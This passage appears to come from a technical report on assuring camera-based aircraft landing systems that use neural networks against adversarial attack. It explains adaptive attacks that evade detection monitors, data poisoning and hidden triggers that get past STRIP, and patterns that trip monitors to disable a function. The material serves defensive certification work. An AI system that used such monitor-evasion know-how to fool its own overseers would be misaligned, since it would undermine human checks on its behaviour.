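A maker might want to credit several defences as security measures, including a cross-check that limits what an attacker can falsify. Researchers have tested many of these defences on flight functions, but mostly against fog, noise and other ordinary disturbances, or against attacks that did not take the defence into account. An assessor also needs to know how a defence affects normal operation, because one that often rejects good inputs can itself create a failure condition.

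### Why the attack must be designed against the defence

An adaptive attack is designed with knowledge of the defence it must overcome. Suppose that a landing system has a second network that gives each image a suspicion score and rejects images with high scores. An ordinary attack looks for the pattern that causes the largest position error. An adaptive attack looks for the pattern that maximises

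position error − *c* × suspicion score

where *c* is the weight the attacker gives to avoiding detection. With copies of both networks, this search is hardly more difficult than the ordinary one. The resulting pattern may cause a smaller error, but the system accepts the image.

*Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018) examined nine defences accepted at a leading conference. Seven relied on disrupting the gradient, which standard white-box attacks follow to find harmful inputs. The harmful inputs still existed, but the standard attacks could no longer find them. Attacks adapted to each defence defeated six of the seven completely and the other partly.

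By 2020, developers generally knew to try adaptive attacks. Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues still defeated 13 published defences whose developers had tried such attacks themselves (*On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, 2020). People who have built a defence tend to stop attacking it once their attack fails, which is a good reason to apply EASA's requirement for independent checking to attack tests in particular.

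An adaptive test can also fail because the attack is poor. The tester can check this by removing the limit on how much the attacker may change the image. The attack should then succeed every time, and if it doesn't, the tester has to fix it before drawing any conclusion about the defence.

Adaptive tests of flight functions are rare. *Robust Object Detection Under Adversarial Patch Attacks in Vision* (2025) describes one of a detector that tracks objects in camera images. In the AirSim simulator, the hardened detector reduced the success rate of adaptive attacks with printed patterns. Most of the results below come from easier tests, so they are better evidence of a defence's drawbacks than of its effectiveness against attacks.

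### Adversarial training

In adversarial training, developers attack their own model while they train it. For each batch of images, they search for changes that increase the model's error, then train the model to give the correct answer on the altered images. They have to repeat the search for each batch because training changes the model's weaknesses. If a search takes ten steps, training needs roughly 11 times as much computing as ordinary training.

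Li and colleagues tested this step on runway detection by training their model with and without it. It reduced the average error from 43.9% to 21.4% on attacked synthetic images and from 48.5% to 29.0% on attacked real images. They compared results only on attacked images, so we cannot tell from this test whether the training made the model worse on ordinary ones. During training, the network also rescales its internal values differently for clean and altered images, which raises the question of which scaling to use in flight, when nobody can label the incoming images as clean or altered.

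Li and colleagues trained and tested with the same attacks. A harder test is to train against one attack and test with others. *ASGARD* (2026) did this for drones whose attacker alters one of four control channels (pitch, roll, thrust or gain). After training on pitch attacks alone, the ASGARD defence completed 77% of missions under the other three attacks and crashed in 7%. An earlier defence, ARMOR, completed 49% and crashed in 35%. ARMOR's results varied widely between attacks. It completed 80% of missions under gain attacks but only 18% under roll attacks, when it crashed in 81%. A manufacturer that tested ARMOR only against gain attacks would have thought it fairly safe. The three test attacks were new to ASGARD, but they were not designed to defeat it.

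Researchers have studied the defence most thoroughly on small colour photographs. *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* (Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and Kailkhura, 2024) reports that one of the best models reached 74% accuracy under attack when each colour value could change by up to 8 of 255 levels. Ordinary models classify nearly all of these photographs correctly when not under attack. The paper estimates that people would reach only about 90% on the attacked images, because some of the changes alter what the picture shows. These figures apply only to small changes in every pixel, so a maker worried about printed patterns has to train and test with printed patterns.

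Adversarial training can justify a somewhat lower level of threat if adaptive tests show that attacks have become harder. But the remaining error rate is far too high for a maker to treat the threat scenario as closed.

### Input filters

An input filter is meant to remove the attack before the image reaches the model. *The Unseen Adversaries* (2026) lists several filters for printed patterns, including PatchZero, which sets the suspicious region to zero, and Segment and Complete, which detects the pattern and removes it. According to the paper, a shortage of shared test data has held back work on such defences.

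Developers sometimes report how often a filter finds the pattern. This is a poor measure of protection, because a filter can find a pattern but remove too little of it, or remove part of the runway as well. *Revisiting Adversarial Patch Defenses on Object Detectors* (2025) tested 11 defences against 13 kinds of attack on networks that detect pedestrians, and confirmed that accuracy in finding patterns does not reliably indicate how well a defence works. The paper recommends measuring the detector's precision and the attack success rate with the filter in place. For a landing system, the maker should also measure the position error, because the safety assessment depends on it.

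Runways make filtering difficult because the painted stripes at the threshold form a high-contrast pattern, much like the ones a filter is meant to remove. Blurring the whole image is no better, since according to *Mechanistic Interpretability for Learning Assurance of a Vision-Based Landing System* (Valentin, Beyer Bruvik and colleagues, 2026), a runway several kilometres away may be less than ten pixels wide, and an error of more than two pixels in its corners can shift the calculated position by hundreds of metres.

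In *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning*, Dario, Chenevier and colleagues (2026) tested a runway detector on images blurred to imitate a badly focused camera. The share of images with an error rose from 20.2% to 24.6% with the weakest blur and 61.6% with the strongest, which gives an idea of the errors a blurring filter might cause. Retraining on blurred images would probably recover some of the lost accuracy. Even so, a maker that proposes such a filter should compare the errors it causes on every approach with the attacks it might prevent on a few.

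### Detecting inputs outside the operational design domain

A monitor is needed to meet EASA's requirement to detect inputs from outside the operational design domain. Dario and colleagues tested three on the same runway detector. The position monitor checks whether the aircraft is within a normal landing path, using its measured position and attitude. The appearance monitor checks four properties of the image, including brightness and the amount of edges, against their usual range in the training data. The internal monitor compares values in the network's last layer with the values that layer produced for correct detections in training.

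The table gives the results on 2,212 synthetic images of 79 runways that the detector had not seen. The last column is calculated from the others.

| Monitors in use | Wrong and rejected | Wrong but accepted | Correct but rejected | Errors among accepted images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 20.2% | 0% | 20.2% |
| Position | 4.6% | 15.6% | 15.9% | 19.6% |
| Appearance | 4.1% | 16.1% | 15.0% | 19.9% |
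| Internal | 4.0% | 16.2% | 6.6% | 18.1% |
| All three | 9.7% | 10.5% | 31.1% | 17.7% |

Together, the monitors halved the share of images with an undetected error, but mainly by rejecting 41% of all images. Rejecting the same number at random would have caught errors on 8.2% of all images, compared with the monitors' 9.7%. Among accepted images, the error rate fell only from 20.2% to 17.7%. Nearly four in ten of the internal monitor's rejections were real errors, the highest proportion of any monitor.

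The definition of an error was strict, so some images counted as errors had a box that was only slightly misplaced. Dario and colleagues consider the loss of availability too high for safety-critical use.

In their tests with degraded images, the appearance monitor reduced undetected errors to 1.2% of images in the thickest simulated fog, but it rejected 95% of all images. With the weakest level of random noise, it rejected 99.8%, although the detector was still right on two thirds of them. The researchers argue that a high rejection rate is acceptable because such conditions are rare. That holds for weather and faulty cameras, but an attacker who can disturb the camera slightly could make the monitor shut down the function at will.

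The same monitor would probably miss a small printed pattern. A pattern covering 20 by 20 pixels of a 640 by 640 image fills about 0.1% of the area, so even turning that area from black to white would change the average brightness by only 0.1% of the full scale. The position monitor may rely on GPS, which an attacker can spoof.

Valentin, Beyer Bruvik and colleagues monitored the features that a landing network computes internally. They broke these down into 512 components and found that 34 were enough to distinguish images with a runway from images without one. Given one image of each kind, the monitor would score the runway image higher about 96% of the time. Most of the 34 components respond to structures such as runway edges and threshold markings, so a reviewer can inspect what the monitor detects.

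Nobody has yet published an attack on this monitor, but its design suggests one. Its components can raise the score but not lower it, so an attacker would need only to add runway-like features to a scene, without hiding anything that looks wrong. Even without an attacker, a camera-based landing system briefly tracked a river with two bridges as if it were a runway during a 2021 flight test in Florida, according to Daedalean and the FAA's *VLS Project Report*. The system's out-of-distribution detector, meant to recognise unfamiliar images, was unfinished and switched off, so it is unknown whether it would have rejected the river. Photographs of such scenes would be an inexpensive test for any runway monitor.

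### Checks on training data

Monitors examine inputs in flight, whereas checks on training data are meant to keep poisoned examples out of the model. The basic measure is a record of where each image and label came from, with a cryptographic hash, a short code that changes if anyone alters the file. A matching hash proves that an image has not changed since the maker recorded it, but cannot be used to detect earlier tampering.

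Public collections are especially exposed because many of them list web addresses rather than storing the images. Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues (2023), in *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical*, calculated that $60 would have bought enough expired web domains to control 0.01% of the images in two large collections, which is 40,000 images in a collection of 400 million. Runway data come from fewer places. The collection that Valentin, Beyer Bruvik and colleagues used combines two simulators with two sources of satellite images, so a maker could realistically examine each supplier.

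For synthetic runway images, the maker can also check every label instead of a sample. The data include the virtual camera's position and attitude, and the runway's coordinates are public. A short conventional program can calculate where the corners should appear and report any label that differs by more than, say, one pixel. An attacker could pass this check only by also falsifying the camera data to match the false labels. Real photographs are harder to check because the camera's exact position is less certain.

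Such checks also find unintentional problems. Dario and colleagues compared 12,212 training images with their own definition of the operational design domain, found that only 64% were inside it, and removed the rest. A maker that skipped this step would have trained its model partly on landings it did not intend to support.

### The STRIP test for hidden triggers

STRIP is a test for inputs that contain a hidden trigger, and EASA names it as an example for checking a model before it enters service. Gao, Xu and colleagues (2019) introduced it in *STRIP*. The test blends the input with many unrelated pictures and runs the model on every blend. An ordinary picture of a stop sign becomes hard to recognise when blended with other signs, so the model's answers become uncertain. If the picture contains a strong trigger, the model keeps giving the attacker's answer with high confidence. The test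 measures the uncertainty of each answer by its entropy,

−Σ *p* log₂ *p*

where *p* is the probability the model gives to each class. The sum is zero when the model is certain and largest when all classes are equally likely. An unusually low average over the blends indicates a trigger.

Gao and colleagues' test missed fewer than 1% of triggered inputs on handwritten digits, small photographs and road signs when it was set to reject 1% of clean ones. The landing system in the Florida tests took six images a second, or 360 on a one-minute approach, so the same setting would reject three or four clean images on every approach. With 100 blends per image, the network would also have to run 600 times a second.

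Tang, Wang and colleagues (2021) evaded STRIP in *Demon in the Variant* by planting triggers that work only on certain kinds of picture, such as one type of road sign. When STRIP blends the picture with others, it weakens the trigger along with everything else, so the model's answers look normal. In aviation, the equivalent might be a mark that misleads the model only at one airport.

STRIP also can't be applied directly to a landing system, because the model returns corner coordinates rather than a class. A maker could instead measure how much the coordinates vary between blends, but a trigger that shifts each corner slightly from wherever the model would have placed it might leave that variation unchanged.

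EASA's suggestion is also difficult in practice, because STRIP examines one input at a time and detects nothing unless that input contains the trigger. Before the aircraft enters service, the maker does not know what the trigger looks like. The maker can plant its own triggers in copies of the model and measure how many STRIP detects. This gives evidence of how sensitive STRIP is to similar triggers, but the maker would still need to run STRIP in flight to get any protection from it.

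### Redundancy under attack

Two detectors protect against each other's errors only if they seldom fail together. Suppose that each is fooled in 10% of attacks. If they fail independently, both are fooled in 0.1 × 0.1 = 1% of attacks. But if 60% of the attacks that fool one detector also fool the other, the figure is

0.1 × 0.6 = 6%

The second detector then removes only 40% of the successful attacks, where the maker had counted on 90%.

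A maker could run EASA's check for uncorrelated errors on ordinary test images and find no correlation, because one detector makes more errors in low sun and the other in rain. This result would not show that their errors are uncorrelated under attack. An attacker can search for a single pattern that fools both detectors, and detectors trained on the same images may share weaknesses that never appear in normal weather. The maker has to measure the correlation on attacks, including attacks designed against both detectors together.

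Such a measurement needs more attacks than one might expect. If the maker tries 200 attacks and 20 fool the first detector, only those 20 show how often the second fails at the same time. If 12 of them also fool the second, its true failure rate on such attacks could be between about 36% and 81%. Even if none of the 20 did, that rate could be as high as 14%, which would make the joint rate 1.4% rather than the 1% expected if the detectors failed independently.

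Using different sensors is usually better than using different networks, because a pattern on the ground does not affect a radio signal. An attacker then needs two attacks that work at the same time and produce matching errors. However, an error in either sensor can now interrupt the function. If each sensor is wrong on 2% of approaches and the system stops whenever they differ, it will stop on nearly 4% of approaches.

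Sensors that look independent may also depend on the same data. The landing system in the Florida tests took each runway's width from a database and calculated distance from the runway's apparent width. On one approach, a slightly wrong width in the database made the system underestimate its distance and height. If an attacker reduced the stored width by 10%, every calculated distance would be 10% too short. A second camera with a different network would agree with the first if it used the same database. The maker therefore has to check where each channel gets its data before claiming that one attack cannot affect both channels.

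### Runtime monitors and false alarms

One of the best-developed monitors for camera-based landing checks whether the model's output is geometrically possible. *Predictive Uncertainty for Runtime Assurance of a Real-Time Computer Vision-Based Landing System* (Valentin, Katz et al., 2025) adapts it from a method that GPS receivers use to detect faulty satellites. The network locates the four runway corners and estimates the uncertainty of each location. The system then calculates the aircraft position that best fits the four locations, works out where the corners should appear from that position, and measures the mismatch. If the mismatch is large compared with the estimated uncertainty, at least one corner is probably wrong.

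Four corners give eight coordinates, and the aircraft's position and orientation account for six unknowns. That leaves two spare measurements for the check. If the errors are normally distributed, the chance that ordinary noise pushes the mismatch above a threshold *τ*, measured in standard deviations, is

false-alarm rate per image = e^(−*τ*²/2)

A threshold of 3.7 gives about one false alarm in 1,000 images. On an approach with 360 images, the chance of at least one false alarm is 1 − 0.999³⁶⁰, or about 30%, if the images are independent. To have a false alarm on only one approach in 1,000, the maker has to raise the threshold to about 5.1. A real error then has to be about a third larger before the monitor is likely to detect it. The calculation assumes that the network estimates its uncertainty accurately. A network that underestimates its uncertainty will set off many more false alarms.

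Beyer Bruvik, Valentin and colleagues (2026), in *Protection Levels for Vision-Based Pose Estimation*, added a limit on the errors that the check misses. This protection level has two parts:

protection level = *g* × *λ* + *k* × *σ*

Here *λ* is the largest mismatch a fault can cause and still have more than the permitted probability of escaping detection, and *g* converts that mismatch into an error in metres. The term *k* × *σ* allows for ordinary noise. With invented values of *g* = 4 m, *λ* = 8, *k* = 5 and *σ* = 3 m, the protection level is 4 × 8 + 5 × 3 = 47 m. If the landing tolerates an error of only 40 m, the system signals that it is unavailable.

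The limit applies to the faults that the method assumes. With four corners and six unknowns, it can cover an error in only one corner. It could cover more with additional points on the runway or an orientation measured by another instrument. The calculation also assumes that corners fail independently, so if each has a 1 in 1,000 chance of being wrong, it puts the chance of all four being wrong in the same image at 1 in 10¹². A false runway painted on the ground would move all four at once. The false corners would still fit a possible aircraft position, so the mismatch would be close to zero and no threshold could detect the error. The GPS method also cannot detect a spoofer that forges every satellite signal consistently.

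An attacker who fails to mislead the system may still be able to switch it off. The protection level rises in proportion to the uncertainty the network outputs, so a pattern that only increases this uncertainty can push the protection level over the limit at which the monitor interrupts the function. Suppose that the monitor normally does this on one approach in 1,000, and that the fallback, such as a conventional radio receiver, independently fails on one in 10,000. Both would then be lost on one approach in 10 million. If the attacker places a pattern that triggers the monitor on every approach, the aircraft always depends on the fallback, and the rate of losing both rises to one in 10,000.

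When assessing the loss of the function, the maker should therefore assume that an attacker can cause it at will. If the loss is a minor failure condition, replacing a dangerous error with an interruption is worthwhile. But if an aircraft is landing in fog with the camera as its only precise guide, the interruption may be as dangerous as the error.

Requiring several rejections in a row makes the function harder to switch off. If the monitor interrupts the system only after six consecutive rejections, a brief flash of light has no effect. However, the system may give false guidance for one second before it is interrupted, and an aircraft at 70 m/s travels 70 m in that time.

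### Fallback to a conventional system

A monitor has to give its warning early enough for a response. In *System Safety Monitoring of Learned Components Using Temporal Metric Forecasting*, Sharifi, Stocco and Briand (2024) studied this for an aircraft that uses a camera to follow the centreline of a runway and must stay within 5 m of it. Their monitor forecasts the aircraft's distance from the centreline a few moments ahead and raises a warning if the pessimistic end of the forecast exceeds the limit. The best of the four forecasting methods was most accurate when it forecast only as far ahead as the minimum reaction time.

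How early the warning must come depends on the fallback. Suppose the aircraft taxis at 5 m/s, an attack has turned it 10° away from the line, and the fallback is to brake at 2 m/s². The aircraft drifts sideways at 0.87 m/s. If the system needs one second to react, the aircraft drifts 0.87 m before braking starts and another 1.1 m before it stops. The warning has to come before the aircraft is about 3 m from the line. A warning at 4.5 m would be too late, even if it were perfectly accurate.

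This monitor checks for danger to the aircraft rather than signs of an attack, so it works the same way whether the cause is a pattern, a fault or a patch of oil. But it needs a trustworthy measurement of the distance from the centreline, which Sharifi and colleagues obtain from GPS. An attacker who falsifies both the camera image and the GPS position could keep the forecast within limits while the aircraft leaves the runway.

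A conventional fallback works best when it has its own inputs and leads to a state that is safe without the model. A taxiing aircraft can stop, but an aircraft on approach must climb away, which requires enough height and fuel, and a crew or autopilot with accurate information about where the ground is.

### Handover to the pilot

Makers often name the pilot as the last protection, and pilots have information that the model lacks. On the second test flight in Florida, FAA pilots could see the runway in the evening light when the landing system could not detect it. The system was intended for small aircraft in daylight and good visibility, and its supported range ended 0.3 nautical miles (about 560 m) before the runway. A pilot taking over there at 35 m/s would have a clear view and 16 seconds before reaching the runway, so handover is a credible mitigation in those conditions.

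A defence that relies on the pilot responding to an alarm becomes less credible as the time available shrinks. Suppose a monitor takes one second to raise an alarm, the pilot takes five to understand it and act, and the aircraft needs another four to begin climbing. These ten seconds fit within the 16 seconds that an airliner has at a height of 60 m, but not within the four seconds it has at 15 m.

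A crew can have time to respond when automation hands over control and still fail to recover the aircraft. In 2009, ice blocked the speed sensors of Air France flight 447 over the Atlantic, and the autopilot disconnected. According to the final report of the French investigators, the BEA (2012), the crew had more than four minutes before the aircraft hit the sea but did not recognise that it had stalled. It was obvious to them that they had control, but not why the autopilot had disconnected or what state the aircraft was in.

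A failure that triggers no alarm is worse than one that does. In 2009, a faulty altimeter on a Turkish Airlines Boeing 737 approaching Amsterdam indicated that the aircraft was almost on the ground, and the automatic throttle reduced the engines to idle. The Dutch Safety Board (2010), in *Crashed during Approach, Boeing 737-800, near Amsterdam Schiphol Airport*, found that the crew did not notice the falling speed until the stall warning sounded at about 140 m. Nobody had attacked the aircraft, but a successful evasion attack would look much the same, with the automation accepting a false value and following it smoothly. A manufacturer cannot claim that pilots will catch such an error just because the correct information is on the instrument panel.

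False alarms weaken the pilot's response further. If the monitor gives a false alarm on one approach in 1,000 and detects a real attack on one in a million, only about one alarm in 1,000 is genuine. Pilots who have learned this from experience may reasonably suspect the monitor before they suspect an attack.

In its guidance, EASA accepts reliance on an AI system only if the person can still oversee it, and treats anything beyond that as overreliance. EASA also expects the maker's tests to cover the system's users. For a security measure, the relevant test is a simulator session in which crews are not told that the system's guidance will become false, run both with and without an alarm from the monitor. The number of crews tested limits the failure rate the maker can claim, since showing that fewer than one crew in 1,000 would fail takes about 3,000 crews with no failures. A maker can therefore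 seldom justify more than modest credit for the pilot as a safeguard. Where a missed attack would be catastrophic, the maker needs a protection that works before the pilot has to act.

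## Expert judgement and the safety argument

Attack experiments, proofs and tests of defences each cover part of a threat scenario. Experts must judge the rest, such as how easily someone could obtain a copy of the model or get close to a runway. They must then decide whether the evidence and their judgements together justify approval. Structured methods let other people check the experts' reasoning and make the experts less likely to overlook an attack.

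### Attack trees, STPA-Sec and SISMECA

An attack tree is a fault tree with an attacker's goal at the top instead of a failure. The Italian Ministry of Defence recommends starting from what needs protection, such as the integrity of the aircraft's software, and tracing every way an attacker could compromise it. For ADIMA, the LED-recognition system, the attacker's goal might be to install a model that mistakes other devices for LEDs. One way is to steal the maker's signing key and infect a mechanic's laptop. Another is to corrupt the training data before the maker signs the model.

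In a fault tree, engineers would multiply the probabilities of stealing the key and infecting the laptop. They cannot multiply grades of difficulty, so they commonly rate a route by its hardest step and the goal by its easiest route. If stealing the key is very hard and corrupting the data is moderately hard, the goal is moderately hard, and better protection for the key would not reduce the risk. This rule is crude because it gives a route with one hard step the same rating as a route with five.

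A tree also contains only the routes somebody thought of. For makers without intelligence about likely attackers, the ministry lists seven types of attack to consider at a minimum, including supply-chain attacks, malware and injected data. The list omits evasion attacks, so a maker that relied on it could miss one, such as a pattern laid beside a runway.

STPA-Sec, which William Young and Nancy Leveson introduced in 2013, starts from the control of the aircraft instead of the attacker. Analysts list the losses they want to prevent and draw a diagram of who or what controls what. For each command, they ask when it would be dangerous to give it, withhold it, mistime it, or stop it too soon or too late. They then look for ways an attacker could cause each of these situations. For a runway detector, "steer left" is dangerous when the aircraft is already on the centreline, and a misleading pattern,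 a false satellite position or a poisoned model could each trigger that command.

STPA-Sec suits machine learning because it can identify hazards that arise without any component failing. During an evasion attack, for example, the camera, the computer and the program may all work as intended. But STPA-Sec produces no likelihoods, so analysts can end up with a long list of scenarios and no order of priority.

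SISMECA goes through a system row by row. It descends from failure modes, effects and criticality analysis (FMECA), a table in which engineers list how each part can fail and how serious the effect would be. An intermediate version, IMECA, replaced the failures with intrusions. Illiashenko, Kharchenko and colleagues (2023), in *Security-Informed Safety Analysis of Autonomous Transport Systems Considering AI-Powered Cyberattacks and Protection*, then divided the column for effects into one for security and one for safety, so that analysts can concentrate on attacks that might hurt people. Illiashenko and colleagues calculate the criticality of each row as

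criticality = probability × severity

with an optional third factor for how hard it is to recover. The entries are low, medium or high, so the multiplication amounts to looking up a cell in a table.

In their aviation example, the researchers consider an attacker who jams the GPS signal of a surveillance drone. The security effect is loss of control, and the safety effect is the damage an uncontrolled drone could do. The researchers rate both probability and severity as medium. They lower both ratings to low once there are security measures, meant to reduce the probability, and safety measures, meant to reduce the severity. All these ratings are their own judgements. They also rated GPS spoofing, which lets an attacker choose where the drone lands, as more critical than jamming, but their safety table for the drone covers only jamming. A manufacturer of large aeroplanes would have to do nearly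 the reverse and cover spoofing, because only spoofing counts as an electronic attack.

Each row in SISMECA describes one attack, so an analyst can easily miss a combination, such as a misleading pattern used with a false GPS position, that an attack tree would show. A maker could use STPA-Sec to find dangerous outputs, attack trees to work out how someone might cause them, and SISMECA to record the results for each part.

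### How far experts agree

Attack trees and SISMECA both depend on people's ratings. In the 2013 study *Towards a More Systematic Approach to Secure Systems Design and Analysis*, 39 security professionals rated ten attack routes, made up of 26 steps, in a scenario written by CESG, then the British government's authority on information security. Individual ratings varied, but combining them gave a consistent result. However, combining ratings does not correct a mistake that everybody shares. For example, a panel before 2024 might well have agreed that making collision-avoidance equipment detect a false aircraft was close to impossible, because earlier attempts had failed.

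Experts are often unsure of their own ratings too. In *The Effect of Security Education and Expertise on Security Assessments* (2018), 73 people scored 30 software vulnerabilities and were confident in only 39% of their 1,924 valid assessments. Professionals were confident in 48% of theirs, and students with security training in 51%.

Agreement improves when raters share detailed instructions. In *Beyond the Mandate* (2026), a study of a payment system for AI agents, eight people answered a fixed set of questions about each threat after practising on two examples. A formula turned their answers into a severity band, which matched the original assessor's in 111 of 120 cases. In *A Deterministic and Auditable AI Security Risk Assessment Framework* (2026), two assessors rated the strength of 30 security controls from 0 to 3. They gave the same rating in 60% of cases and were within one level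 of each other in 96.7%. One recurring reason for disagreement was that a document described a control but nothing enforced it. Better evidence of whether controls are enforced could settle such disagreements.

Those two studies measured agreement about severity and about the strength of protections, which are easier to judge than what an unknown attacker will do. In *A New Methodology for Information Security Risk Assessment for Medical Devices* (2020), four heads of information security at large health organisations estimated the likelihood of specific attacks and of general types of attack. The estimates built from the general types were 0.13 higher on average, so the researchers subtracted 0.13 from each of these. This made the averages match but did not show which set was closer to the truth. Aviation has the same difficulty, because there are too few recorded attacks on aircraft systems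 to check estimates against.

The Italian ministry's directive includes an example method that combines five grades of attacker capability with five grades of exposure to give one of five probability levels. Moving either grade by one step changes the probability level in 24 of 40 cases. If the resulting risk is acceptable, the required assurance level is E, the weakest; if it is too high, the level depends on severity and can be as strict as A. Two competent assessors who differ by one step on a catastrophic condition near the boundary of acceptable risk could therefore arrive at the strictest level and the weakest.

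The method also adds up scores for qualities such as the attacker's experience, knowledge and equipment. If these three were each scored out of five, an attacker with five for experience, five for knowledge and one for equipment would reach 73% of the maximum, even if the attack were impossible without the right equipment.

A maker can limit these problems by having experts rate narrow questions independently before discussing them, and by recording the reason for each rating. It should also repeat the assessment with every disputed grade one level worse. If the required security measures stay the same, the disagreement does not matter. If they change, the maker needs better evidence or a design that depends less on the disputed grades.

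### Estimating the likelihood or assuming success

Safety engineers and security engineers disagree about whether such grades should count. Some think a maker should estimate how likely an attack is and take credit for its difficulty. Others think the maker should assume the attack succeeds and ensure the outcome is still safe.

The best argument for estimating likelihood is that no aircraft is safe against an attacker with unlimited access. Someone who can rewrite the software in every flight computer can defeat any protection, so a rule that assumed every attack would succeed would ground every modern airliner. Attacks also differ greatly in difficulty. Laying a sheet on the grass near a runway takes a few minutes, while forging a well-designed digital signature without the key may be impossible. A manufacturer that ignored this difference would spend as much on preventing the unlikely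 attack as on preventing the easy one.

However, the difficulty of an attack depends on what attackers know, which a leaked model or a newly published method can suddenly change. The unexplained collision-avoidance commands near Washington came less than six weeks after CISA had judged attacks on collision-avoidance systems unlikely outside a laboratory. The Italian ministry concedes that estimating the probability of an attack is "not entirely correct from a strictly mathematical standpoint", because an intelligent attacker chooses the time and the method. It provides a way to estimate it anyway, arguing that the analysis cannot proceed without an estimate.

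A safety argument that assumes an attack succeeds relies on the system's design, which the maker knows well. If the aircraft stays safe whatever the model outputs, a new attack on the model does not change the conclusion. The safety assessment already includes a similar rule that no single failure may be catastrophic, however improbable. The ministry applies this idea to attacks by requiring that no single vulnerability can defeat all the countermeasures and cause a significant safety event.

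It is difficult to decide how many successful attacks the maker should assume at once. If attackers control the camera, the satellite receiver and the cockpit display at the same time, nothing is left to keep the aircraft safe. But assuming only one successful attack at a time means judging combined attacks to be unlikely, so the safety argument still depends on a judgement of likelihood. The safe outcome is also usually to switch the function off, which lets an attacker disable it at will, and during a landing in fog there may be no safe outcome.

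The ministry's own guidance shows how hard it is to keep the two approaches apart. When the threat is unknown, engineers assume the unwanted event has happened and trace it back to its possible causes. They then weight each route by factors such as the time and effort an attacker would need.

The ministry also suggests a way to include attacks in the numerical safety target. For large aeroplanes, it assumes 100 potentially catastrophic conditions and adds 10% to that number to cover attacks. If the total target is 10⁻⁷ per flight hour, the share for each condition falls from 10⁻⁹ to about 9.1 × 10⁻¹⁰. The ministry acknowledges that there is no established rationale for choosing a figure such as 10%. The adjustment also makes the limit on ordinary failures slightly stricter without making any attack less likely.

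Civil aviation combines the two approaches. AMC 20-42 gives credit for the difficulty of an attack through the "level of threat". According to the news site MeriTalk, the FAA's proposed security rule, *Equipment, Systems, and Network Information Security Protection* (2024), would require applicants to include the likelihood of exploitation in their analysis. But EASA also wants systems with machine learning to fail safely under unforeseen attacks, which means designing for an attack that succeeds. *Guidelines for Space, Earth Observation, and AAM AI-based Solution Development* (Vidal Franco and Neophytides, 2026) likewise lists a deterministic fallback, one whose behaviour engineers can fully predict, among the conditions for putting such systems into operation.

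Where an attack on a machine-learning model could have hazardous or catastrophic results, the evidence favours assuming that the attack succeeds. Adaptive attacks have defeated most published defences, and ratings of attackers' skill and knowledge go out of date quickly. It is easier to justify treating an attack as difficult when it requires access that the maker controls and can check, such as access to a signing key. For less severe failure conditions, grading attacks by likelihood is a reasonable way to decide what to fix first.

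### From a model's errors to a probability of failure

For ordinary errors, engineers can improve on a grade by deriving a limit on a model's errors from a safety target. *Relating System Safety and Machine Learnt Model Performance* (Pai, 2025) shows how, using the example of a system that warns pilots when a taxiing aircraft approaches a "No Entry" sign. A neural network looks for the sign in 12 successive images, and the system confirms the sign if the network finds it in at least six. The safety assessment allows the system to miss a sign on at most 2 in 10,000 taxi runs.

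If the network misses the sign in each image with probability *p*, and the images are independent, the system fails when there are seven or more misses:

probability of failure = Σ C(12, *k*) *p*ᵏ (1 − *p*)¹²⁻ᵏ, for *k* from 7 to 12

Here C(12, *k*) is the number of ways to choose *k* images out of 12. With *p* = 0.1, the result is about 5 × 10⁻⁵, a quarter of the limit. The result reaches the limit at *p* = 0.124. A network that misses one sign in ten can be good enough because the system does not depend on a single image. Pai calculates that the maker needs about 26,400 independent test images to show that the measured miss rate is within 0.012 of the true one, with at most a 1 in 1,000 chance of being wrong.

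But successive images of one sign are not independent. If glare makes the network miss every image on one taxi run in ten and none on the others, the miss rate per image is still 10%, but the system fails on 10% of runs, which is 500 times the limit. Pai therefore uses the formula only to set requirements and insists that makers verify them with realistic sequences. To show that the system meets the limit using whole taxi runs alone, a maker would need about 15,000 runs without a failure.

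A landing aid outputs a position or a deviation rather than a yes or no, so its maker needs a different measure. *Safety Process for AI-based Application* (Dalla Corte, 2026), a thesis written with Leonardo Helicopters, proposes the exceedance rate, the share of outputs whose error is above a set threshold. If the threshold is the largest safe error, an exceedance corresponds directly to a failure condition, unlike an average error.

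None of these figures carries over to inputs that an attacker chooses. Pai defines the probability of failure as the total probability of all the inputs that the model gets wrong:

probability of failure = Σ Pr(*x*), over every input *x* with a wrong output

Pr(*x*) is the probability that the input occurs in normal operation. A scene with a specially designed pattern beside the sign practically never occurs by chance, so it adds almost nothing to the sum even if the model gets it wrong every time. An attacker who builds that scene raises its probability from almost zero to one. The model and its measured error rate have not changed, but the system now fails on every run past that sign. Pai's example excludes this case by assuming that nothing in the scene resembles the sign and that no adversarial changes enter the images.

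Pai suggests that future work could count failures on abnormal inputs as a separate part of the error rate, based on how often such inputs occur. That could work for fog or a dirty lens. For attacks, suppose that attackers target a share *α* of taxi runs and succeed in 40% of their attempts. The total probability of failure is then

(1 − *α*) × 0.00005 + *α* × 0.4

which stays below the limit only if attackers target fewer than about one run in 2,700. Nobody can measure *α* in advance, and it may be zero for years and then high at one airport for a week.

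Statistical guarantees may also fail under attack. *Robust Vision-Based Runway Detection through Conformal Prediction and Conformal mAP* (2025) uses conformal prediction to add a margin to the box that a network draws around a runway. The method sets the margin from test images so that the box covers the true runway in a chosen share of cases. This guarantee holds only for new images of the same kind as the test images, and an attacker may supply a different kind.

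### An illustrative case: guidance from a runway detector

An assurance case is a structured argument that a system is acceptably safe or secure for a stated use. It consists of claims, evidence, and arguments that explain why the evidence supports the claims. The aircraft, figures and test results in the example below are imaginary.

A small airliner has a camera in its nose. A neural network finds the four corners of the runway. A conventional program then calculates the aircraft's position from them and shows the pilot how far to steer left or right. The pilot flies by hand, in daylight, with the runway in sight. The guidance disappears at a height of 100 m, about 32 seconds before touchdown at 60 m/s on a 3° slope.

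The safety assessment identifies two failure conditions. If the guidance disappears early, the pilot continues by eye or climbs away, so the condition is minor. If the guidance is wrong by more than 20 m for over three seconds without a warning, it could lead the aircraft well off the runway centreline at low height. Because the pilot can see the runway, the maker classifies this condition as major, with a limit of about 10⁻⁵ per flight hour and development assurance level C. In fog, the same error could be catastrophic, and EASA's current guidance would exclude the function.

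The main protection is a cross-check with satellite navigation. A separate computer that uses no machine learning compares the camera-based position with the satellite position and removes the guidance if they differ by more than 15 m for one second. The satellite position is accurate to 5 m, so an error that passes the check can be at most 20 m if the satellite signal is genuine.

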